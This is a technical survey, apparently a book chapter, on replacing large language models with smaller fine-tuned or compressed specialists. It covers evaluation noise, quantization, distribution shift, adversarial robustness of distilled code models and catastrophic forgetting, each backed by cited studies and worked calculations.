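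Those last two figures compare whole texts, and most differences in wording leave the decision unchanged. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured changes in both wording and correctness on a model with 4 billion parameters. Restarting the server changed the text of 24.6 per cent of replies, but only 1.4 per cent switched between right and wrong. Sending the same requests in a different order changed the correctness of 1.7 per cent. Long mathematical solutions were the most affected, because one different word early on can change everything after it. In one problem, after Rane switched on a speed feature that should not affect answers, the model added one word to a sentence and then arrived at 13 instead of the correct 26.

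Blagojevich and Sunderland, in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, counted how many flips from compression remain after allowing for such noise. They tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list, and gave every version the same 2,400 questions. The table counts all changed answers.

| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
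|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, 16-bit model (vLLM software) | 0 | 4 |
| Server restarted, 4-bit model (vLLM software) | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software, 16-bit model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size raised from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Compressed from 16 to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compressed from 16 to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Compression to 4 bits changed far more answers than any source of noise. The gentlest 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21, and this was a real effect of compression, because the software that ran it changed no answers when the researchers restarted it with the 16-bit model. Restarting the 4-bit version changed 20 answers, but that is the wrong comparison, since noise has to be measured with the same software and, ideally, the same version of the model.

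The noise floor also has to come from more than two runs. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model three times, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers. Rane's three restarts differed from one another on 25 to 62 of 3,380 items. An automatic test that used the pair with the fewest differences as its floor then rejected the third run, although the model had not changed. Rane recommends at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order.

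A company that runs its own models can sometimes remove the noise. All of Rane's reruns were identical with arithmetic routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, though the model ran about 4 per cent slower. A company that rents the original model through a provider's interface usually has to measure the noise instead.

The retailer can use the noise floor to judge how much of the disagreement to take seriously, but it needs correct answers from another source to determine which model is right. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Cloudflare's 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another.

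### A specialist that matched the records better than the original

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a specialist had to replace a noisy original. When a home-care agency needs someone to cover a client's shift, its software asks a language model whether to contact each caregiver. One shift can require up to 1,000 of these yes/no decisions. The system uses a language model instead of fixed rules because the records contain free text, gaps and contradictions, and agencies differ about what counts as a conflict.

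The original model was GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, so this case doesn't test a specialist against the strongest models available. Wang first settled the system's behavior by editing the prompt. With an early prompt, the system approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change raised that to 40.

Wang then turned the original's recorded decisions into 11,621 training and 1,604 validation examples from 17 organisations. Wang left out rejections whose explanation named no "hard conflict", because the system was not supposed to reject anyone for a weaker reason. Wang used LoRA to tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model, on this data.

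The test used the 880 validation cases with prompts short enough for the models' serving setup. Wang also reran GPT-5.4-nano on a random 150 of them to measure the noise floor.

| Compared with the recorded decisions | GPT-5.4-nano, rerun | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Qwen3-4B, tuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.727 | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.913 |
| Malformed outputs | 0 | 23% | 12% | 0 |
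| Share of recorded rejections it approved | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.231 | 0.232 |
| Share of recorded approvals it rejected | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Median time per decision (seconds) | 7.1 | 14.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The untuned model's agreement was measured only on cases where it produced a usable answer. The malformed outputs ruled out the tuned 4-billion-parameter model, since other software has to read every decision. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model produced none. Wang estimates it would cost $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand decisions if the company kept its hardware fully busy, compared with $1.90 to $7.70 for the original.

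A specialist can match the original's records better than the original itself does, partly because training averages out noise. Suppose the original would approve a certain caregiver 84 per cent of the time. Its recorded answer and a later rerun will agree only about 73 per cent of the time. A specialist that has learned from many similar cases and always gives the more likely answer will approve the caregiver every time, matching 84 per cent of such records.

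A calculation that does not appear in Wang's paper suggests that averaging can't be the whole explanation. Assume that the recorded answer and the rerun are independent draws from the same probabilities, and let *p* be the probability of the original's more likely answer. It agrees with itself when both draws give that answer or both give the other one:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 2p^2 - 2p + 1 = 0.727$$

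This gives *p* ≈ 0.837. A model that always picks the more likely answer would therefore match the records 83.7 per cent of the time on average, and no model that sees only the prompt can be expected to do better. If the original's answers are more consistent on some cases than on others, this limit is even lower. The specialist's 0.913 is well above the limit.

The rerun covered only 150 cases, so sampling error could account for some of the gap. Wang gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.65 to 0.79 for the original's self-agreement and 0.89 to 0.93 for the specialist's agreement. Even if self-agreement were 0.79, the ceiling would be only about 0.88, which is still below the specialist's interval, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

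The removal of some rejections could also explain the disagreements. If Wang filtered the validation cases as well as the training cases, weakly justified rejections would be missing from the records, but the original model could still produce them on the rerun, where they would count as disagreements. The specialist's training data contained no such rejections. This would fit the table, where the original rejected 30.5 per cent of the caregivers it had earlier approved and the specialist rejected only 1.1 per cent of them. However, Wang reports that the rerun complied fully with a required "hard-conflict" prefix, so the filter might have kept its rejections.

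OpenAI may also have changed the hosted model between the recordings and the rerun, or the rerun may have used different settings from the live system. Rerunning the original twice in the same week would help separate these explanations. If the two fresh runs agreed with each other on 90 per cent of cases but with the old records on only 73 per cent, random noise would not be the main cause of the mismatch. Until someone does this, 0.727 is too doubtful a noise floor to support the conclusion that the specialist is more consistent than the original.

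### Fewer errors, but more of one kind

Agreement with the records can't show whether the specialist makes better decisions, so Wang asked a professional home-care scheduler to judge 192 cases without knowing which model had given which answer. These cases included all 77 where the specialist differed from the recorded decision. The scheduler sided with the specialist on 48 of the 77 and with the original on 29. That is a net gain of 19 correct decisions in 880, or 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for the whole difference in estimated accuracy between the specialist (0.888) and the original (0.866).

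The specialist also made wrongful approvals more often than the original and wrongful rejections less often. Among caregivers the scheduler would reject, the original approved 19.9% and the specialist 27.3%. Among those the scheduler would approve, the original rejected 9.8% and the specialist 2.4%. Together with the overall accuracies, these rates imply roughly the following numbers of errors in the 880 cases.

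| Error, by the scheduler's judgement | Original | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a caregiver it should have rejected | 62 | 85 |
| Rejected a caregiver it should have approved | 56 | 14 |
| All errors | 118 | 99 |

This was hard to see in the comparison with the records. The specialist approved 23.2 per cent of the caregivers whom the original had rejected, but the original approved 21.8 per cent of them on the rerun, so the two looked much the same. The paper's figures imply that in about 71 of the 77 disagreements, the specialist approved someone whom the original had rejected. For the specialist, this contradicts Wang's statement that the disagreements were mostly wrongful rejections, which the paper regards as the harmless kind of error. Removing weakly justified rejections from the training data may have made the specialist more likely to approve.

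The overall rate of agreement with the records would not have revealed the change. A specialist with the opposite tendency, which rejected 71 caregivers the original had approved and approved 6 the original had rejected, would also have an agreement rate of 0.913, but it would leave agencies with fewer people to call.

The real specialist avoids about 42 wrongful rejections and adds about 23 wrongful approvals, so it is an improvement only if a wrongful approval does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That may well be true when an approval only puts someone on a contact list and a person checks the choice before the shift. If nobody checks, and an approval can send an unsuitable caregiver to a frail client, the original's mistakes are probably less harmful.

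These estimates rest on one scheduler's judgement. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when all of them are suitable, so some of the "wrongful" approvals may reflect this habit rather than a real conflict. The 48 to 29 result is also only modest evidence. The 95 per cent interval for the specialist's share of the disagreements runs from 51 to 72 per cent, and the calculation ignores any similarity between cases from the same agency. The specialist was not yet handling live decisions when Wang wrote, so every figure comes from replaying past decisions.

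## Inputs unlike the training data

Wang's training and test cases came from the same 17 home-care organisations, so the results don't show how well the specialist would perform at another organisation. A new organisation might keep its records in a different style or handle situations that the original 17 did not. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for any difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use.

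The messages that the retailer's sorter receives could shift in several ways. The retailer could start selling furniture, and customers would then write about a new topic, assembly. Customers could also begin to dictate their messages, which would change the wording but not what they want.

The mix of requests can also change while every message still looks familiar. Suppose a certain phrase is 20 times as common in fraud messages as in billing messages. If fraud messages make up 1 per cent of the two kinds combined, a message with that phrase has a 17 per cent chance of being about fraud. If a wave of card thefts raises the share to 5 per cent, the chance becomes 51 per cent, and the same message now belongs in the fraud queue. A specialist has learned the old share from its training examples, whereas the retailer can at least mention the thefts in the general-purpose model's prompt.

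If the retailer adds a fifth queue for repairs, it can describe that queue in the original model's prompt the same day, but a specialist with four fixed outputs must be retrained before it can choose that queue. Some small models read the list of options along with each message and can accept a new one without retraining, though perhaps not reliably.

People may also word their messages to fool the model. They will look for wording that works, so the model's average accuracy on unusual messages can overstate how well it resists these attempts.

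A specialist is likely to lose more performance than the original model when inputs differ from the training data. Fine-tuning reinforces any cue that predicts the right answer in the training examples, including cues that work only there. If nearly every past message with the words "too big" was about clothes to return, the specialist may learn to route messages with those words to returns. It will then misroute a customer who asks whether a sofa is too big for the delivery van. The original model did not train on the retailer's messages, so it is less likely to depend on that cue. Fine-tuning can also erode the model's earlier abilities, but a misleading cue can cause errors even if those abilities are intact.

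### A larger drop can still leave higher accuracy

The choice between a specialist and the original model depends on how accurate each is on each kind of input and on how often each kind arrives. Papers on distribution shift often report how far a model's accuracy falls, which isn't enough on its own to make this choice. For example, a specialist that falls from 94 to 84 per cent loses more accuracy than an original that falls from 80 to 78, but it is still more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

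Suppose the retailer's specialist is right on 94 per cent of familiar messages and 55 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and the original on 91 and 85 per cent. If a share *u* of messages is unfamiliar, their overall accuracies in per cent are

$$\text{specialist} = 94 - 39u, \qquad \text{original} = 91 - 6u$$

The two are equal when 33*u* = 3, or at about 9 per cent. With 5 per cent unfamiliar messages, the specialist wins by 92.1 to 90.7. With 20 per cent, it loses by 86.2 to 89.8. In general, when the specialist is ahead on familiar inputs and behind on unfamiliar ones, the break-even share is

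$$u^* = \frac{\text{lead on familiar inputs}}{\text{lead on familiar inputs} + \text{deficit on unfamiliar inputs}}$$

A specialist with a bigger lead can handle a much larger share of unfamiliar inputs before it falls behind. Christou and Tsoumakas measured a lead of about 13 points for their 3-billion-parameter model over GPT-5.4. With that lead and the same 30-point deficit, the specialist would stay ahead until 30 per cent of inputs were unfamiliar.

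Small specialists fairly often beat larger general-purpose models on familiar inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model with 405 billion parameters answer training questions under long, carefully written prompts. They then trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to give the same answers from a short prompt. On some datasets, these students matched or beat the large model's accuracy when it was prompted without solved examples. However, the students had trained on questions from the same datasets, so the result is evidence about accuracy on familiar inputs (the 94 in the example), not on unfamiliar ones (the 55).

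An ordinary test set gives a poor estimate of the figure of 55, because it contains so few unfamiliar messages. If the retailer checks 200 recent messages and finds 10 unfamiliar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their share runs from about 3 to 9 per cent, and the upper end is close to the break-even point. Ten messages are also far too few to estimate either model's accuracy on such messages. The retailer would have to collect unfamiliar messages deliberately and test on them separately.

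### Distilled students on new kinds of text

Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, measured the accuracy of a teacher and a student on data like their training data and on data unlike it. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The teacher was BERT, with 110 million parameters, and the student was a version of TinyBERT with 4.4 million. The researchers trained both on SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions, and tested them on MNLI, which covers other kinds of text such as magazine articles. They also tested them on SNLI-hard, a set of caption questions that are hard to answer from superficial cues.

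| Model | Familiar captions (%) | New genres, group 1 (%) | New genres, group 2 (%) | Hard captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT teacher | 90.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.3 |
| Small model, no teacher | 78.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| Small model, distilled | 80.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| Distilled, with generated text | 80.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Distilled, with its own errors repeated | 80.3 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 65.9 |

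The teacher lost about 16 points on the new genres, and the distilled student lost 23 to 25. The student trailed the teacher by 10 points on familiar captions and by roughly twice that on the new genres.

The small model's size and earlier training are more likely than distillation to explain its loss of accuracy on new text. The small model trained without a teacher lost about as much, and distillation raised its accuracy by about two points on both familiar and new text. When Stacey and Rei distilled BERT into another model of the same size, the student did slightly better than its teacher on the new genres.

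To narrow the gap, they generated text resembling the inputs the student would later receive. They gave GPT-3, a large language model, only a short description of each genre, such as "a sentence from a popular magazine article", and asked it to write sentence pairs. They did this for four of the five genres in group 1 and produced 47,955 pairs. All the text they generated for their experiments, including two other sets, cost about $100. The teacher then gave its probabilities for each pair, and the student learned to match them. This raised the student's score by 1.4 points on group 1 and by 2.3 on group 2, for which they had generated no text. These gains were small, and the student remained at least 15 points behind its teacher.

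The source of the labels for the generated text mattered a great deal. GPT-3 had written each pair to fit a requested answer, so the small model could be trained on those answers instead of the teacher's labels. But the requested answers were unreliable, and training on them reduced accuracy on the new genres to about 46 per cent, some 9 points below the small model trained without the generated text. Accuracy on familiar captions barely changed, from 78.3 to 78.2 per cent, so a test on those captions alone would not have revealed the damage.

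The last row of the table shows a different remedy, which increased how often the student saw the training examples it had got wrong. This raised the score on the hard captions by almost 6 points but lowered it on the new genres by nearly 2. Using both remedies together kept most of each gain. A company therefore needs to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing a remedy. Stacey and Rei averaged the distilled results over ten training runs, so the small differences are fairly trustworthy for these models. However, they tested only short sentence pairs, and the models are now old.

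### Strong on one benchmark, weak on the next

Performance falls much further in detectors of machine-written text, a common kind of specialist. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model with 125 or 355 million parameters, on each of four benchmarks. With no special design, it matched or beat most of the purpose-built detectors published with those benchmarks. They then tested each detector on the other three benchmarks. The table shows how much machine-written text each one caught when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written texts.

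| Trained on | IntelLabs: peer reviews (%) | MAGE: ten kinds of text (%) | FAID: academic writing (%) | MIRAGE: five kinds of text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

A detector's score on its own benchmark did not predict where it would fail. The detector with an almost perfect score on peer reviews caught one in thirty machine-written texts on MAGE, but the detector trained on MIRAGE did better on peer reviews than on its own benchmark.

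The choice of measure can also hide a failure. On FAID, the MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it ranked a random machine-written text above a random human one 92 per cent of the time. But at the strict threshold it caught only 4.2 per cent of machine-written texts, because some human texts received the highest scores. Shen and colleagues also trained the detector on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth. They report that it confidently labelled most of the human writing as machine-written. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would miss these errors.

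An unfamiliar subject area seems to reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar generating model. On FAID's task of telling human, machine and mixed writing apart, accuracy was 93.7 per cent on familiar material, 92.7 per cent with an unfamiliar generating model, and 72.7 per cent with an unfamiliar subject area. Further tuning on examples from the new subject area raised accuracy there to 91.5 per cent. Pooling the other benchmarks to get more training data helped much less. This suggests that a company may gain more from a modest sample of the new inputs than from a large supply of old ones.

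These results don't show that a large general-purpose model would detect machine-written text better. The only untuned model in the transfer table was a detector OpenAI released in 2019, and it performed poorly throughout.

### Inputs changed to mislead the model

Shift caused by an attacker is harder to sample, so researchers simulate it. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) did this for models that read code in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*. The models had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing and whether a piece of code has a security weakness. The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each with 125 million parameters. The students were far smaller and were made by two methods, AVATAR and MORPH. Most students were within 3 points of their teachers' accuracy.

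The attack programs renamed variables, which changes nothing about what the code does, and kept trying new names until the model's answer changed or they ran out of attempts. The researchers counted how many correct answers each attack overturned. In the worst case by ratio, one attack overturned 16.9 per cent of CodeBERT's correct answers on matching code and 48.6 per cent of its AVATAR student's. If that attack covered every correct answer, the teacher's accuracy would fall from 96.7 to about 80 per cent and the student's from 93.1 to about 48. (The paper's summary speaks of a loss up to 285 per cent greater, but the published attack rates imply at most about 188 per cent.)

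The students were easier to mislead in 20 of the 24 comparisons that used renaming alone. In three of the other four, the difference was 2 points or less. In the fourth, an attack overturned 55.8 per cent of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers on matching code but only 43.6 per cent of its MORPH student's. When an attack also rearranged the code, the student was easier to mislead in seven of eight comparisons.

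The rates for security weaknesses were high for every model, up to 90.8 per cent. Before any attack, each model was right only about 60 per cent of the time on that task, so many of the correct answers were probably close decisions that were easy to overturn.

MORPH trains its students to resist such rewriting, among other goals. *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* reports that MORPH's students are 47 per cent more robust than AVATAR's, with equal or higher accuracy. In tests by Awal and colleagues, MORPH's students were more robust than AVATAR's when distilled from CodeBERT, but those distilled from GraphCodeBERT did worse on security weaknesses under all three renaming attacks. *MoEKD* (2026), another paper on distilled code models, states that students of a single teacher often lose robustness even when the training method is designed to preserve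 it. A company that expects manipulated inputs should therefore test the finished specialist against attacks rather than rely on the method's reputation.

Awal and colleagues later built MetaCompress, a testing tool that works without attacks or correct answers. It gives teacher and student the same inputs and compares their answers, probabilities, confidence and calibration. It found discrepancies of up to 62 per cent, but that figure includes differences in probability as well as in answers, so it is not the share of inputs on which the two models gave different answers.

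### A compressed model on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Khan and Tiwari, at Intel, studied how inputs unlike the training data affect a model compressed after training. They tested Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters that reads a text, a question and a list of named options and gives each option a probability. They used a version fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic cases, such as support tickets to route and hardware failures to classify. They compressed it in more than a hundred ways and counted the answers that differed from the uncompressed model's.

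The evaluation used three sets of questions. The first had 1,221 new cases with the same kinds of question and option as the training data. The second had 273 cases about human resources, with twelve options the model had never seen. The third had 800 questions from public tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.

| Change to the model | Familiar questions: answers changed (%) | New options: answers changed (%) | Public tests: answers changed (%) |
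|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (bf16) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4.3 | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| Top 6 of 28 layers deleted | 0.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Top 12 layers deleted | 44.0 | 25.3 | 62.5 |
| Top 12 layers deleted, then distilled | 8.6 | 11.4 | 45.0 |

In all 35 configurations compared this way, the flip rate was at least as high on the public tests as on the familiar questions, and typically about four times as high. Rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes changed no answers, so noise doesn't explain the difference. New options alone raised the flip rate in only about half the configurations.

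This is probably because more of the model's decisions were close on the public questions. Its first choice was less than 2.7 times as probable as its second on 59 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent of the familiar questions.

These flips did little harm to accuracy, mainly because the uncompressed model's accuracy was already low. It got only 37 per cent of the public questions right, when guessing would get about 25. Rounding to 4 bits changed 171 answers, of which 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The experiment therefore shows that decisions become unstable on unfamiliar inputs, but not how much accuracy a compressed model would lose on unfamiliar inputs that the uncompressed model handles well.

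The distilled version would be the easiest to misjudge. Khan and Tiwari deleted twelve layers, then trained the shortened model to match the full model's probabilities on the original 2,818 cases. Its accuracy on familiar questions returned to 87.4 per cent, against 88.0 for the full model. A company that tested only on such questions would see almost no loss, yet nearly half the answers on the public tests had changed. Training on the correct labels instead gave similar results, except on the new options, where the distilled version was 81.3 per cent accurate and the label-trained version 75.8. Nobody tested whether training on more varied text would have preserved more of the full model's answers.

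Retraining a model that still works can also make its answers differ more from the original's. With only eight layers deleted, distillation raised the share of changed answers on familiar questions from 2.5 to 5.8 per cent, although accuracy rose slightly.

Another way to save memory is to delete vocabulary entries, so that rare word pieces are processed as "unknown". Keeping only the word pieces found in the training texts changed 2.3 per cent of answers on the synthetic questions, and keeping only the 5,000 most frequent changed 9.2 per cent. Inputs about a new product line or in a new language would contain more of the deleted pieces.

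### Confidence can change before the answers do

Deleting layers lowered the model's confidence well before it changed many answers. With seven layers deleted, about 1 per cent of answers on the synthetic questions had changed, but average confidence had fallen from 92 to 35 per cent. A company that sent every answer with confidence below 80 per cent to a person would then be sending nearly all of them.

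Khan and Tiwari measured the damage with *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Deleting six layers raised it from 5.9 to 39.2 per cent. They could repair most of this with a single number, the temperature *T*, which rescales the model's scores *z* before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

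The best temperature for the six-layer cut was 0.24. If two options have scores 0.5 apart, the leading one has a probability of 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.89 at 0.24. Changing the temperature doesn't reorder the options, so the answers stay the same. Fitting the temperature on labelled cases reduced the error to 2.8 per cent. Choosing it only to bring the probabilities close to the uncompressed model's, which needs no labels, reduced the error to 3.6 per cent.

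Adjusting the temperature was a less reliable repair on inputs unlike the training data. On the human-resources questions, the temperature fitted with labels from other tasks left a calibration error of 14.8 per cent. The temperature matched to the uncompressed model left 7.1 per cent, close to that model's own 7.5. On the public tests, the uncompressed model was overconfident, with an error of 20.0 per cent. The compressed model had an error of only 7.5 per cent there because its confidence and accuracy were both low, and the repair made its calibration slightly worse.

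### A word counter that beat the model

Khan and Tiwari also compared Laya with a much simpler kind of specialist, training one classifier for each of six tasks. These classifiers weight words and word fragments by how distinctive they are and fit a formula to the weights. Together they answered 89.9 per cent of 1,008 questions correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent for the fine-tuned Laya. Each classifier was about 2 MB and answered in about a millisecond, while Laya was 804 MB and took 132 milliseconds.

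The researchers point out that the comparison was uneven. The classifier for the multilingual task had 1,707 examples, while Laya had trained on 399, and the human-resources classifier had 443, while Laya had none. Based on the published scores, Laya was right about 92 per cent of the time across the other four tasks, compared with about 88 per cent for the classifiers.

Still, the cheapest specialist may be good enough for one fixed question with many labelled examples. It is also the most vulnerable to some kinds of shift, because it needs new training examples whenever the question or the options change. Khan and Tiwari did not test the classifiers on unfamiliar inputs.

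Language models wrote and labelled all the questions except those in the public tests, and most of the findings come from one model design. In repeat tests on a different underlying model, rounding to 4 bits had a similar effect, changing 13.2 per cent of all answers compared with 11.0 per cent on the original. Deleting six layers changed 21.4 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent on the original. A company can't assume that the same cuts will change as few answers on another model.

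### How far real requests shift

Whether this matters depends on how much a company's inputs change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared the English requests across months, places and user groups, with users grouped by how early they had joined and how often they wrote.

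MAUVE scores the similarity of two collections of text, and a score closer to zero means they differ more. In WildChat, the score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later requests but only 0.05 between requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo. A retailer that opens in a new country may therefore see its inputs change more than one that keeps the same customers for a year, although a retailer's messages vary less than those in WildChat, where users could ask for anything.

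To see the effect on models, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, place or group and the OpenAI models' replies to them. They then tested each model on requests from another period, place or group, comparing its replies with those of the same base model trained on data that included such requests. GPT-4o judged which reply was better. In one case, a model trained on requests from the early months lost 53 per cent of comparisons on later requests and tied 15 per cent.

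On average, the model trained on the other data lost 73 per cent of comparisons, and 88 per cent when the shift was between user groups. The paper calls these figures performance drops, but they measure how often the model lost rather than a loss of accuracy, and a model can lose 88 per cent of comparisons by being slightly worse nearly every time. The replies in WildChat also came from several OpenAI models, so if one group had used a stronger one, the model trained on that group's data would have learned from better answers.

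Both models in each comparison were specialists in some sense, and the study does not include the large model that either might replace. Its results give the retailer a reason to collect examples from the customers the specialist will serve, but they don't show whether the large model would handle those customers better.

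## Abilities lost in fine-tuning, and ways to keep them

Fine-tuning can also cause errors on unfamiliar inputs by damaging abilities the model already had. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the training loss measures only performance on the task. If the retailer tunes a model on English messages and their queues, the loss stays the same when the model gets worse at reading Polish, so nothing in the training corrects the damage.

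The damage arises because different abilities use the same weights. For example, a model might have only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both starting at 1. The new task requires them to add up to 4, and an older ability requires *w*₁ to stay at 1. Weights of 1 and 3 would satisfy both. But the training loss, (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 4)², depends only on the sum, so each update moves both weights by the same amount. Training ends at 2 and 2, where the model has learned the new task but lost part of the older ability.

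In a real model, a small change Δθ in the weights changes the loss on another ability by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx \nabla L_{\text{other}}\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where *H* describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If earlier training brought the model close to its best on that ability, the first term is near zero and the second is positive. Moving twice as far in the same direction then does about four times the harm. Directions that the ability doesn't depend on cost nothing.

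Fine-tuning can remove abilities that even a model that only sorts inputs into four categories needs. The model may have to read a second language, find the request in a long email thread, follow a new line in its prompt, or return its answer in the exact format that other software requires, and the training examples may not exercise any of these abilities. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

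A specialist can also lack an ability because the small model it came from never had it. The remedies for forgetting can't help with that, so the retailer should test the small model before tuning as well as after.

### How much early specialists lost

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of pretrained image models with training only a new final layer and leaving the rest of the network fixed. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate on images similar to the training data but 7 points less accurate on images that differed from it.

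Their explanation starts with the new final layer, which has random weights at first. Its early errors cause large changes in the rest of the network. These changes alter the network's features (its internal description of an image) for images like the training data, but leave the features of other images mostly unchanged. The final layer then fits the altered features but not the others. Training the final layer first, and then the whole network, beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on images like the training data and by 10 points on images that differed from it.

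Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, measured a much larger loss in language models. They tuned four sizes of FlanT5, an open model already trained to follow instructions, on about 130,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the solutions. They tested general ability with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks such as working out dates and judging causes. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning.

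| Parameters | School mathematics (%) | General tasks, direct answers (%) | General tasks, step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Each model gained about 10 points on the mathematics test and lost nearly all its ability to reason step by step about anything else. The teacher scored 63.1 per cent on the same test, so even the best specialist was still far behind. The largest model's score on another set of mathematics problems fell slightly, from 39.7 to 35.6 per cent.

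Stopping the training early would not have prevented the loss. At the first check of the 3-billion-parameter model, after 10,000 examples, its score for step-by-step reasoning on the general tasks had already fallen to zero. Most of its improvement in mathematics came after that check.

Some of this loss may have come from a change in how the models formatted their answers. Several of the general tasks have only a few possible answers, so even guessing would score above zero. The tuned models that scored zero had probably stopped answering in a form the test could accept. They may have kept the knowledge, but a company can't use it if its software can't read the output.

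### Training on general data as well

In the two-weight example, including examples of the older ability in the training set adds (*w*₁ − 1)² to the loss, so training ends at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3. Mixing general examples into the task data, often called *replay*, works the same way.

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of replay in building Gemini for Google. Google trained its Gemini model on about a trillion tokens of internal code, code reviews and documentation. The customised model is no smaller than the original, so a reduction in size doesn't explain the abilities it lost.

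In the first attempt, Google trained Gemini further on the internal data after its general training had finished. In the second, it started from a checkpoint saved before general training had finished and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data. The table shows the share of problems each version solved on its first try.

| Version | Data science (%) | Code from a description (%) | Competitive programming (%) |
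|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| First attempt | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Second attempt | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The second attempt recovered 70 to 89 per cent of what the first had lost. Google made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The model still lost some ability outside coding. It scored 16 per cent lower than standard Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 6 per cent lower on olympiad mathematics. Kini and colleagues write that the model's reasoning was preserved, and it did score 3 to 4 per cent higher on two reasoning tests.

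These losses probably matter little for the work the model does. In a blind trial with 29,000 Google developers, the customised model needed 23 per cent fewer rounds of conversation than standard Gemini, and about 17 per cent more of the code developers accepted remained in their final submissions.

Replay makes training longer because every general example takes computing time. Most companies couldn't copy Google's version because they have neither the original training data nor the unfinished checkpoints of the model they are tuning. They can use public instruction data instead, but it protects only the abilities it exercises.

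### Staying close to the starting model

Other remedies limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. LoRA, for example, allows only low-rank changes to the weights. In 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues, tested this on Llama 2 models tuned on code and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, models tuned with LoRA kept more of their earlier ability than fully fine-tuned models but learned less of the new subject. Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Kini and colleagues ruled out LoRA without testing it, arguing that it lacks the capacity to learn from a trillion tokens. A retailer with 50,000 labelled messages has far less to teach the model, so the restriction is less likely to hurt performance.

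A *KL penalty* limits changes in the model's behaviour instead of its weights:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{start}}\right)$$

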